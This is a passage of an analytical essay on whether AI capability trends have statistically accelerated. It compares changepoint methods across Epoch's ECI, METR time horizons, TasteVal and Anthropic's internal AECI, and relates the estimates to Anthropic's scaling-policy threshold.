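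Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies this test on a larger scale. For ECI, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Alexander Barry fitted each model to the data up to June 2024, predicted the later scores, then added one observation and repeated the process. They had decided in advance to judge the models mainly on predictions up to six months ahead.

They compared eight curves. One was a straight line, another had separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third could bend once if that improved the BIC. The other five were smooth curves that can steepen over time, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic acceleration to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

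The authors applied these curves to four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index they built from mathematics benchmarks, and another from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. They prepared the data in four ways. The first kept only record-setting models, and the second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily series, one by holding each record flat until the next and the other by drawing a line between consecutive records. Drawing a line prevents a burst of frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

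On three of the four measures, progress since 2023 had clearly sped up rather than following a single straight line, and fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. These broad conclusions were the same under all four ways of preparing the data.

The split has another advantage over a bend at a searched date. Whether a model is a reasoning model depends on how its developer built it, so the label comes from outside the scores, much as a station's log might record a moved thermometer. The split is still not quite equivalent to a date chosen in advance, because it was chosen in 2026, when reasoning models were already known to have done well. The test also uses information about which line each future model belongs to, which a forecaster in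 mid-2024 would not have had.

The report also checked whether dropping a single model, or a tenth of the daily data, would change which curve ranked first. Several of the accelerating curves ranked close together, so the report can't give a precise growth rate. The test is much better at ruling out steady growth than at distinguishing a sudden change from a gradual one.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. This may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setting. There may also be too little data, since WeirdML scores cover only about a year before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer and reinforcement learning works well, so their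 agreement doesn't show that AI has accelerated at everything.

In an update using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI still finds two linear trends. The reasoning frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models between March 2023 and February 2025. No model had beaten the June record of 162.5 by then, although the trend line had reached about 165. The record was still inside the 90% prediction interval, but these data show no sign of a second acceleration.

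### The date and the cause

Epoch's first analysis dated the acceleration to five months before the first reasoning model came out, which is surprising if reasoning models caused the acceleration. The 90% interval for the date, March 2023 to August 2024, also ends before that release.

The first analysis put the bend in the spring of 2024 partly because it did not allow a jump. In the September 2026 update, the line for the reasoning frontier starts nearly 5 points above the non-reasoning line. A single line that can bend but not jump has to steepen early to reach that height. If we extend the reasoning line backwards, it meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. We would therefore expect a jump in September 2024 followed by faster growth to show up in the first analysis as a bend in roughly the spring of that year.

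However, non-reasoning models also seem to have sped up that spring. In the updated scores, the non-reasoning frontier rose by 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then by 10 points in the next 11 months. Epoch's straight line of 6 points a year averages a slow year and a fast one. This comparison depends heavily on GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval from 121 to 130. If the true value is near the bottom of that range, much of the contrast disappears. Still, the comparison suggests that reasoning models may not fully explain the faster progress. Denain and Barry also say that the split isn't perfectly clean, because developers changed several things within a few months.

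The estimated date of the break also varies in METR's data. In an informal refit of the record-setting models, posted online, an analyst left out a random fifth of them a few thousand times and re-estimated the best break date each time. Half of the dates fell between late February and early May 2024, with a median in late April, but one in twenty fell at the start of 2023 or earlier. The true uncertainty is larger than this spread because any two of the reduced samples share most of their models. For a well-behaved estimate, the standard error would be about twice the standard deviation of these dates. Epoch's date of October 2024 for the same measure is about five months later than nearly all of them.

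The break is also less certain in METR's data than in ECI. In response to *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Korenblit fitted a Bayesian model with a bend. The model again put the bend in early 2024 and estimated that the slope rose more than sevenfold. Korenblit then used stacking, which divides weight between models according to how well they predict data left out of the fit. The model with the bend received 64% of the weight and the straight line received the rest, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win". A large estimated change can still be weak evidence if the estimate is very imprecise.

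### False alarms in simulated histories

Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data, so they knew whether an acceleration had occurred. In a typical setup, they generated 600 models over ten years, with capability growing steadily until 2027 and then, for example, twice as fast. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, estimated capability from the scores alone, and fitted a line with one break to the frontier. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slope after the break to the slope before it was above a set threshold.

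When noise was moderate and all models accelerated, the method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two or three months. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect on detection time, but raising the noise from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long.

They then generated histories with no acceleration, and the method still detected one 38% of the time on average. This false positive rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. A detection is therefore weak evidence of acceleration. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, a detection would multiply the odds of one by only about 2.6 at the average false positive rate.

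The high rate is not very surprising, because the rule depends on the slope ratio but not on how precisely the data determine it. A line through a few recent models can easily be twice as steep as the long-run trend by chance, and the search selects the date where the break fits best. Detecting an acceleration within two or three months this way means accepting many false alarms. The authors call their method *ad hoc* and suggest using better ones from time-series statistics.

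On the real data, the same method put a break around April 2024 with a slope ratio of 1.95, just short of the paper's threshold of two. Adding older models reduced the ratio to about 1.7. This agrees with Epoch's later analysis, but it is hardly independent confirmation, since ECI uses the same framework and largely the same data. The simulations show why it matters to check a method on series without a break before relying on it, but they don't imply a 38% chance that Epoch's bend is false, because Epoch used BIC and more years of data after the break.

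### A sharper break in research skill

The largest test statistic comes from a different kind of measure, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which evaluates how well AI systems design and interpret machine-learning experiments. The model being tested proposes experiments, and a second AI system, the same for every model, writes and runs the code. Each run is limited to 40 hours on one H100, a processor widely used to train AI. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and their best attempt on each of the eight tasks became the baseline.

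The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn fitted straight lines to the logarithm of this multiplier for 17 frontier models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5, and ran a sup-F test over every release date that left at least three models on each side. The largest F was 26.5, on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before that date and every 3.0 months afterwards.

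They used a bootstrap to estimate how often chance would produce an F of at least 26.5 if there were no break. They fitted one line to all the models, took the residuals, and drew from them at random to create 3,000 new series around the same line. In each series, they repeated the search for a break date and recorded the largest F. Fewer than one in a thousand series reached 26.5. This method accounts for both the search and the small sample, as Hansen's simulations did.

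The performance multiplier, a second measure from the same runs, compares the quality of the model's final result with the expert's, regardless of how much computing the model used. Its F also peaked in December 2025, at 7.2. That is just above the long-series threshold of 7.0 given earlier, so an analyst relying on the threshold would have announced a break. But in the bootstrap, 12% of the series without a break had a peak F at least that high, so Jaffe and Sherburn kept a single trend, with a doubling time of 14.6 months.

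The two measures are compatible, since a model could learn to reach a given result faster without improving its final result at the same rate. A p-value of 0.12 also doesn't rule out a break in final results. But the headline figure of three months applies to efficiency on these tasks. Whether the scale itself contributes to the break is a separate question.

Jaffe and Sherburn used another bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty of the doubling times. In each of 1,000 draws, they resampled the tasks, then the runs within each task, recalculated every multiplier and searched for the break again. Keeping the date fixed would treat December 2025 as known, although it was estimated from the same noisy data. With the date fixed, the 95% interval for the later doubling time is 2.3 to 4.8 months. Searching again in each draw widens it to 1.7 to 5.0 months, which is still below the interval of 6.6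 to 54 months for the earlier doubling time.

The break fell at GPT-5.2 in only 48% of these draws and at GPT-5.4 (March 2026) in another 20%. In most of the rest it fell at a nearby release, such as Opus 4.5 (November 2025) or Opus 4.7 (April 2026). So there is good evidence that the multiplier began to grow faster around the turn of the year, but much less that the change came at GPT-5.2 in particular. Among the changes tried to the method, dropping the two newest models weakened the evidence for a break the most, but even then 82% of draws had an F above the 5% threshold.

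This acceleration is different from the one in 2024. Epoch's reasoning frontier follows a straight line through December 2025, so general capability does not seem to have sped up then. When Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the multiplier against ECI instead of time, the trend still broke at GPT-5.2 (F = 14.5, p = 0.003). On these tasks, doubling the multiplier took 15.7 ECI points before the break and 4.6 after it, so each step in general capability came with a larger gain in experimental efficiency.

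### Comparison with the climate remedies

Analysts of AI progress already follow much of Lund and colleagues' advice. They include a trend in all these studies, so they can't mistake steady growth for a series of jumps. They also look for only one break at a time, which avoids the problems of binary segmentation but leaves open whether there was more than one.

The analyses differ in how they account for searching for a date. Jaffe and Sherburn follow the remedy most closely, because they repeat the search in every simulated series. Epoch's first analysis includes a BIC penalty for the date and repeats the search in each resample, but gives no p-value. In its second analysis, the best-performing curve uses the type of model instead of a searched date. That analysis also tests all the curves on later data, a step beyond the review's advice. Ho and colleagues set no significance threshold for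 the largest statistic over all dates, but they measured their false-alarm rate.

None of these studies models autocorrelation. Jaffe and Sherburn's simulations draw each residual separately, which removes any tendency for neighbouring models to lie on the same side of the line. If the real residuals have that tendency, a p-value below 0.001 is too low. Climatologists have methods that allow for autocorrelation while searching for changepoints, such as the one in *An MDL approach to the climate segmentation problem* (Lu, Lund and Lee, 2010). Such a method would be harder to apply here, because there are few points and the models are not evenly spaced. Even with 17 evenly spaced points, an estimate of the autocorrelation φ has a standard error of about 0.24, so an estimate of 0.2 would be consistent with no correlation or with a φ above 0.6.

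## The case that a break depends on the analyst's choices

AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, shows how much an analyst's choices can change a result. Nearly everyone who has analysed its 2026 scores thinks they rose faster than before, but their estimates of the ratio of the new slope to the old one range from 1.1 to 4.3. The ratio matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at about twice the earlier rate of progress.

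### Three ratios that share one model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) reported a large jump in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model. Anthropic's analysts compared the growth of AECI before and after a break, placing the break at three earlier models in turn. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the system card, lists the results. The last column below gives a rough calculation of what each ratio would have been if Mythos Preview had scored two points lower.

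| Model at the break | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio | Ratio with Mythos 2 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 | 1.8 |

With the break at Opus 4.6, the later line rests on two models announced 61 days apart. That is a sixth of a year, so dividing by it multiplies any error in the difference between the two scores by six. If Mythos Preview's score is one point too high, the later slope is 6 points a year too high, which is more than a third of the old growth rate. The line from Opus 4.5 has three models spread over 134 days, and the same error changes its slope by about 2.6 points a year. For the line from Sonnet 4.5, the change is about 1.7. (These figures assume that each later line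 is a least-squares fit to the four models named here, starting at the break.)

An error of two points would not be surprising. Most benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, so they can show that it is better than earlier models but not by how much. On the public index, the 90% interval for GPT-4, a much older and more thoroughly tested model, is nine points wide.

All three accelerations in the table depend on the same last point, Mythos Preview, so they are not separate measurements. Without that point there is hardly any bend. In the "before" column, adding Opus 4.5 and then Opus 4.6 to the early line raises its slope only from 14.8 to 15.7. The break date behind the ratio of 4.28 was also found by searching the data, and nobody would have had a reason to put a break at Opus 4.6 before seeing the next model's score.

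The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, did not follow the steeper trend. Anthropic announced it nine days after Mythos Preview and reported that it scored about 1 point above the old trend, while Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. At the old growth rate, Opus 4.7 was less than a month ahead of the trend and Mythos Preview was about five months ahead. Opus 4.7 did not affect the slope ratio, because AECI's trend uses only record-setting models and Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview. In April 2026, an analyst who tracked the frontier would therefore have seen a sharp acceleration, while one who tracked only the Opus models would have seen none.

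Neither is obviously wrong. Mythos is a larger class of model than Opus, so it is a bit unfair to expect Opus 4.7 to match it. Nine days is also far too short for one model to have helped much in building the other. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's gains to factors other than AI speeding up research and concluded, "with less confidence than for any prior model", that the model had not crossed Anthropic's threshold.

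### METR's estimate and the choices behind it

By November there was much more data. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after its staff had spent eleven weeks examining internal records and interviewing employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, which is that AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This ratio is close to two of the three from April and far from the 4.28.

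Even the lower end of the interval is a substantial acceleration, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The analysts' other choices can move the estimate further than that uncertainty does.

The assumption about how task difficulty is distributed has the largest effect. AECI, like ECI, estimates difficulty and capability together, so a different assumption about difficulty stretches or squeezes parts of the scale. Under alternative assumptions, METR's estimates of the ratio of the new rate to the old one ran from 1.1 to 2.9. If the old rate was about 15 points a year, the new rate would be 16 or 17 at the low end, a change nobody would have noticed, and about 44 at the high end. Lund and colleagues' advice to choose based on the data doesn't help much here, because METR found that most of the alternatives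 fit about equally well.

Including models from all developers also lowers the ratio substantially, to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is a correction and 1.9 is too high. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the comparison unfair to Anthropic's models and 1.4 too low. The public evidence is not enough to tell which is right, and both could be partly true.

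The choice between released and unreleased models matters less for the number but more for its interpretation. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's previous published estimate was about 1.7, and the newest internal models raised it to 1.9. With public models alone, Mowshowitz argues, one could still claim that Mythos Preview was a single step up and that progress then went on at its old pace. The internal models continue upwards at the faster rate, which is hard to square with that. (Using them does mean deciding what date to give a model that never came out.)

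The analyst also chooses the baseline. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, and METR acknowledged that this could make the later increase look larger than it is. Summaries of the assessment differ on the comparison period. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, compares the current pace with that of a year earlier, although METR's baseline covers 19 months. A shorter baseline would give more weight to the slow stretch.

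### Why METR still thinks the acceleration is real

Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Besides the 1.9 figure, they relied on the scores of unreleased models, interviews with staff, and internal measures of training and algorithmic progress. They were also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the speedup.

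Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR states that the redactions covered "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions. METR saw evidence it could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster, which is plausible because a measurement that shows how research sped up may well show competitors how to do the same.

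The redactions sometimes remove explanations as well as numbers. One Anthropic researcher quoted in the assessment favours a cause other than AI, but that cause is redacted. METR thinks non-AI factors probably played a large part in late 2025. It guesses that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls that judgement substantially uncertain.

METR's verdict seems to be decent evidence that progress sped up, but much weaker evidence that the ratio is 1.9 rather than 1.5. METR took no payment from Anthropic and kept control of its methods and conclusions. Mowshowitz observes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the team simply found what it expected. However, METR worked from Anthropic's records and did not test the unreleased models itself.

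The published estimates are more consistent in direction than in size. All of METR's estimates are above 1, though one is only 1.1. They are not independent, because they use largely the same models and scores. If Anthropic's models happened to do unusually well on its chosen benchmarks in 2026, every estimate would be too high.

### One speed-up for each laboratory

Some people accept that Anthropic's scores began rising faster but disagree about what this means. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's page of short posts that now includes a reply to METR's assessment, breaks the public ECI frontier down by developer. On this reading, the acceleration that Epoch found in 2024 came from OpenAI, whose models then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's rate of improvement did not increase until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled and Anthropic's models caught up with OpenAI's.

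If so, each company sped up once, and it would be wrong to multiply the two speed-ups together, as if the frontier had doubled its pace in 2024 and doubled it again in 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both companies may have sped up for the same reason, large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. People usually attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents now helping to build AI, but nobody attributed OpenAI's to that, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

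Reinforcement learning is a serious alternative explanation, but the timing doesn't fit perfectly. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, several months before the bend. Perhaps the company used the technique on a small scale at first. It could also be that reinforcement learning started the acceleration in late 2025 and AI assistance kept it going, which is close to METR's own account.

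If a new training method gave Anthropic a single speed-up, its scores should follow a straight line at the new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is increasingly speeding up its own development, the trend should keep getting steeper. A year of data with wide error bars cannot yet distinguish these two explanations, but more data should help.

Grouping developers together can also create a bend when no developer has changed pace. Suppose developer A's best score is 100 + 8t and developer B's is 90 + 14t, where t is time in years, so each improves at a constant rate. A starts 10 points ahead, but B gains 6 points a year on it and takes the lead at t = 10/6, or about 1.67. The best score across both developers therefore rises by 8 points a year before that time and by 14 points a year after it.

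| Year | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 1 | 108 | 104 | 108 |
| 2 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| 3 | 124 | 132 | 132 |
| 4 | 132 | 146 | 146 |

The frontier grows by 8 points a year until t = 1.67 and by 14 a year afterwards, a slope ratio of 1.75. With enough data, a sup-F test would correctly detect this change in slope, but an analyst looking for an event that caused it would not find one. The date of the bend depends only on the starting gap and the difference in growth rates. If B had started at 95 instead of 90, the bend would have come ten months earlier.

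This mistake can only make progress appear to speed up. When one straight line overtakes another, the overtaking line must be steeper, so a frontier made up of laboratories that each improve at a constant rate can accelerate but never slow down. Some apparent accelerations should be expected in any industry where newer competitors are improving faster than the leader.

Company revenues are a real example. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that OpenAI's revenue is growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Most of this acceleration comes from Anthropic making up a growing share of the total. Todd asks whether Anthropic will keep growing tenfold once it can no longer gain share,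 or slow to something like OpenAI's rate.

A change of leader between companies cannot explain a bend in AECI's trend for Anthropic's own models, but a change of leader between classes of model within the company can produce one by the same arithmetic. Anthropic's frontier moved from one line to another when its best model became a Mythos instead of an Opus.

### A jump with a smaller bend

That change of class is central to the reading in dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*. dprkay, who posts on the forum LessWrong, had an AI model redraw METR's graph with different subsets of models and different trend lines. dprkay had expected a large jump at Mythos, because it was a bigger model, followed by a moderate acceleration as Anthropic's staff began to use it. Such a model has one more term than the bent line that Epoch fitted to ECI:

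AECI = a + bt + d × (1 if t ≥ τ, otherwise 0) + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here τ is the date of Mythos Preview, d is the size of the jump, and c is the change in slope. If the model omits d, the later slope must also account for the jump.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose a company's scores rise by 15 points a year, a new model jumps 6 points above the trend, and later models improve from there at the same 15 points a year, so the true slope never changes. From just before the jump to three months after it, scores rise at a rate of 39 points a year, or 2.6 times the old rate. Over a full year with the jump in the middle, they rise 21 points, or 1.4 times the old rate. If the analyst instead fits a least-squares line to evenly spaced models from that year, the slope is 24 points a year, or 1.6 times the old rate.

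The 6-point jump is about the size of Mythos Preview's lead over the old trend, and it came about halfway through the year after October 2025. A jump alone could therefore produce a ratio of around 1.4 to 1.6, not far below the 1.7 estimated before METR's figure. It probably couldn't produce 1.9, although 1.6 is still inside METR's 95% interval. A ratio caused by a jump should also shrink as more models come out, but Anthropic's ratio rose when the newest internal models were included. That rise is the best public evidence against a jump alone, and dprkay accepts that METR's data rule out that explanation.

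Fitting both a jump and a bend, dprkay estimates that the slope after Mythos is 1.63 times the slope before it, which is still a sizeable acceleration but well below 1.9. If the change in slope starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, the ratio is 1.69. The delay makes sense if researchers need time to learn to use a new model and the next one takes time to train. Overall, dprkay guesses that Anthropic improved at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently.

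Leaving out the Mythos models changes the result again. In dprkay's version of that graph, which consists almost entirely of Opus models, recent scores rise by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points for the Mythos line. The two rates can't both last, because Opus would soon overtake the larger model. dprkay suspects that the Opus models are catching up partly through distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Opus models had been the best evidence in April that nothing had changed, but by November they showed the fastest growth.

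dprkay chose these lines after seeing the data, with few models and large error bars, so 1.63 deserves no more confidence than 1.9. The post itself allows that the whole pattern may be noise that happens to fit what people already expected. There is also some doubt about whether a jump is compatible with METR's finding on computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a company can follow a steady long-run trend and still put a lot of that growth into one unusually large model.

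### A threshold inside the range

The difference between a ratio of 1.6 and one of 2.1 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the dangers of its models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold in the version in force since July 2026 if two conditions hold. It must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that the cause is automation by AI rather than more computing power or other inputs.

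METR's 1.9 is just below 2, and its interval extends well to either side, so small choices can move the estimate past 2. In April, Anthropic put the slope of its old trend at 15.7 points a year in the Mythos Preview card and then at 13.6 for the comparison with Opus 4.7, even though both lines ran up to Opus 4.6. The recent slope in METR's analysis is about 29, which is 1.85 times the first figure and 2.13 times the second. This comparison is rough, since Anthropic may have rescaled the index between its two estimates.

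The policy also refers to the *fastest* sustained earlier rate, while METR used the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, which includes the slow stretch. If the fastest sustained rate was 17 points a year rather than 15, a recent rate of 29 would be only 1.7 times as fast. Someone would have to decide how long a fast period must last to count as sustained. The second condition is easier to meet, because it requires only that AI is a plausible cause, and METR's best guess is that AI is the main cause.

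Anthropic's own statements have moved closer to a factor of two. The public version of its August 2026 Risk Report said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident in this than before, because its most concrete tests were no longer capturing increases in ability. The private version was even less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate slightly below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a true factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

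That seems right, because with this much uncertainty, it means almost nothing which side of the threshold an estimate of 1.97 falls on. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

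In early November, Anthropic stated in the papers for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, read that assessment and the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The disagreement is numerically small. Cotra thinks the estimate of about 2 and the judgement that AI is now the main cause satisfy both conditions. That is a fair reading of METR's overall verdict, which rests on more than AECI. On the public AECI numbers alone, the chance that the ratio exceeds 2 looks close to even, and lower for anyone who takes the 1.4 or dprkay's 1.63 seriously.

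Cotra also works out what a doubling would imply about how much AI helps individual researchers, which is much more sensitive to differences in the ratio. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods must supply all of the acceleration, so their rate of improvement must rise by more than the overall ratio. Cotra estimates that methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output is proportional to the square root of the work done, so the amount of work must increase by the square of that factor.

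Applying the same steps to other published ratios gives the following figures.

| Overall ratio | Speed-up in better methods | Speed-up in researchers' work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.4 to 2.8 | 5.5 to 7.8 |
| 2.9 | 3.9 to 4.8 | 15 to 23 |

METR's range runs from AI being a useful office tool to each researcher doing at least two weeks' work in a day. Cotra thinks the true figure today may be about 10, because good ideas become harder to find as research speeds up, and points out that Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times. METR treated that number as very loose evidence because it came from informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji and were judging their own work, not how fast the company's models were improving.

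## Whether the curve or the scale creates the break

People who think AI progress changed pace usually assume that, without a break, it would have followed a straight line on ECI or on the logarithm of METR's time horizon. A sceptic can object that progress follows a smooth curve, with no date at which the pace suddenly changed. They can also object that a unit on these scales represents a different amount of capability as models improve, so the graph could bend without a change in the pace of progress.

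### A curve cut into straight lines

Just as a search for flat levels turned the sea-ice decline into a staircase, a search that allows only straight lines cuts a curve into segments and reports a slope break wherever two of them meet. Suppose an index starts at 100 and its growth rate rises evenly from 5 to 15 points a year over four years:

y = 100 + 5t + 1.25t²

With evenly spaced data, the best pair of lines breaks exactly in the middle. A least-squares line fitted to a segment of this kind of curve has the same slope as the curve at the segment's midpoint, so the first line rises by 7.5 points a year and the second by 12.5. An analyst would report that growth became 1.67 times as fast at year 2, although growth did not change abruptly then. The two lines leave one sixteenth of the squared error of a single line and stay within 0.83 points of the curve. That gap is well within the scatter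 around Epoch's bent line, so an analyst could not distinguish the two lines from the curve in real data.

The date of the break is a partial check on whether it is real. A real break keeps the same date as data accumulate, while a break fitted to this curve moves one month later for every two months of new data. Epoch's April 2024 bend falls about four months after the midpoint of its record, close enough that a smooth curve is a serious alternative. TasteVal's efficiency break falls about a year after the midpoint of its record, which fits a smooth curve less well, though a cluster of recent models could also make the estimated date later.

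### What each shape predicts

The shapes differ more in their forecasts than in their fit to past data. In the table below, the smooth curve above is the assumed truth for four years, three other shapes are matched to those years, and all four are then extended. The jump version grows by a steady 9 points a year, apart from a single jump of nearly 4 points ten months before the end of the data.

| Shape | Year 4 (end of data) | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 8 |
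|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump, same pace before and after | 138 | 147 | 156 | 174 |
| Bend | 139 | 152 | 164 | 189 |
| Smooth acceleration | 140 | 156 | 175 | 220 |
| S-curve, steepest at year 4 | 140 | 153 | 165 | 180 |

With several new models a year, an analyst could probably distinguish the jump from the smooth acceleration within a year, and the bend from the smooth acceleration within two. The bend and the S-curve are still less than a point apart at year 6, so for two years after growth has started to slow, an analyst could still believe that the trend is permanently faster.

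The idea of successive S-curves is harder to test. On this view, each new technique brings a period of fast growth that later slows, so slope breaks are real but temporary. If the expected slowdown doesn't come, a supporter can always answer that another technique must have arrived.

METR's data have the same problem. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four trend shapes that matched past results about equally well. With a straight line on the logarithmic scale, the average forecast for a model that can do month-long tasks was September 2028. With a quadratic curve it was November 2027, and with a curve that has a ceiling, forecasts almost never reached month-long tasks. An online post, *METR Time Horizons*, proposed that the recent fast growth was temporary. It estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and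 predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing and could no longer grow faster than the total.

### A forecast of a plateau

The most direct argument for an S-curve is by Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They took METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025, and fitted

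h = γ / (1 + exp(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

where h is the horizon, d the release date and γ the ceiling. Such a curve looks exponential at first, is steepest at its inflection point and then flattens. They put the inflection at 6 June 2025, before several of the models in the data had come out. METR had also tried an S-curve and placed its inflection far in the future.

Their second model has two parts, because they think reasoning training rescued progress just as ordinary language models were levelling off:

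h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂r(d))

Here b is an S-curve for the underlying model, and r is an S-curve for reasoning that applies only to reasoning models. The estimated inflection points are November 2024 for b and June 2026 for r. This model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

The paper compares the curves by their mean squared error on the horizons. Taking square roots gives a typical error in minutes.

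| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 |
| Two-part model with S-curves | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Two-part model with splines (flexible curves) | 512 | 23 |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

The last row is a reason to distrust the ranking. The two-part model with exponentials nearly reduces to METR's exponential when its reasoning term is close to zero, so it could have scored about 340. It did far worse because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to results on individual tasks, while the table's scores are based on horizons. They fitted only the single S-curve to the score used in the table. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and they present the plateau as a plausible but unproven alternative to exponential growth.

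Scoring in minutes also gives nearly all the influence to the newest models. A 10% error is 16 minutes for a model with a horizon of 160 minutes, but half a minute for one with a horizon of 5 minutes. When the errors are squared, the first counts about a thousand times as much as the second. They would count equally on a logarithmic scale, which METR used to fit its exponential. So the S-curve describes a handful of models from 2025 very well, but models from the previous six years had little influence on it.

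The forecast has since failed, at least in the form the paper gives it. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons for the record-setters around June 2025 as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, so an inflection then implies a ceiling of three to four hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about five hours, which is already above that ceiling, and Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours in February 2026.

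The two-part model allows more growth, but not enough to match later results. METR's old trend, doubling every seven months from about 50 minutes in February 2025, reaches roughly four hours in July 2026. By then both S-curves are past their inflections, so each part of the formula can at most double again, and the ceiling is no higher than about 16 hours. In November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but that is unlikely to explain the difference between 16 hours and 40.

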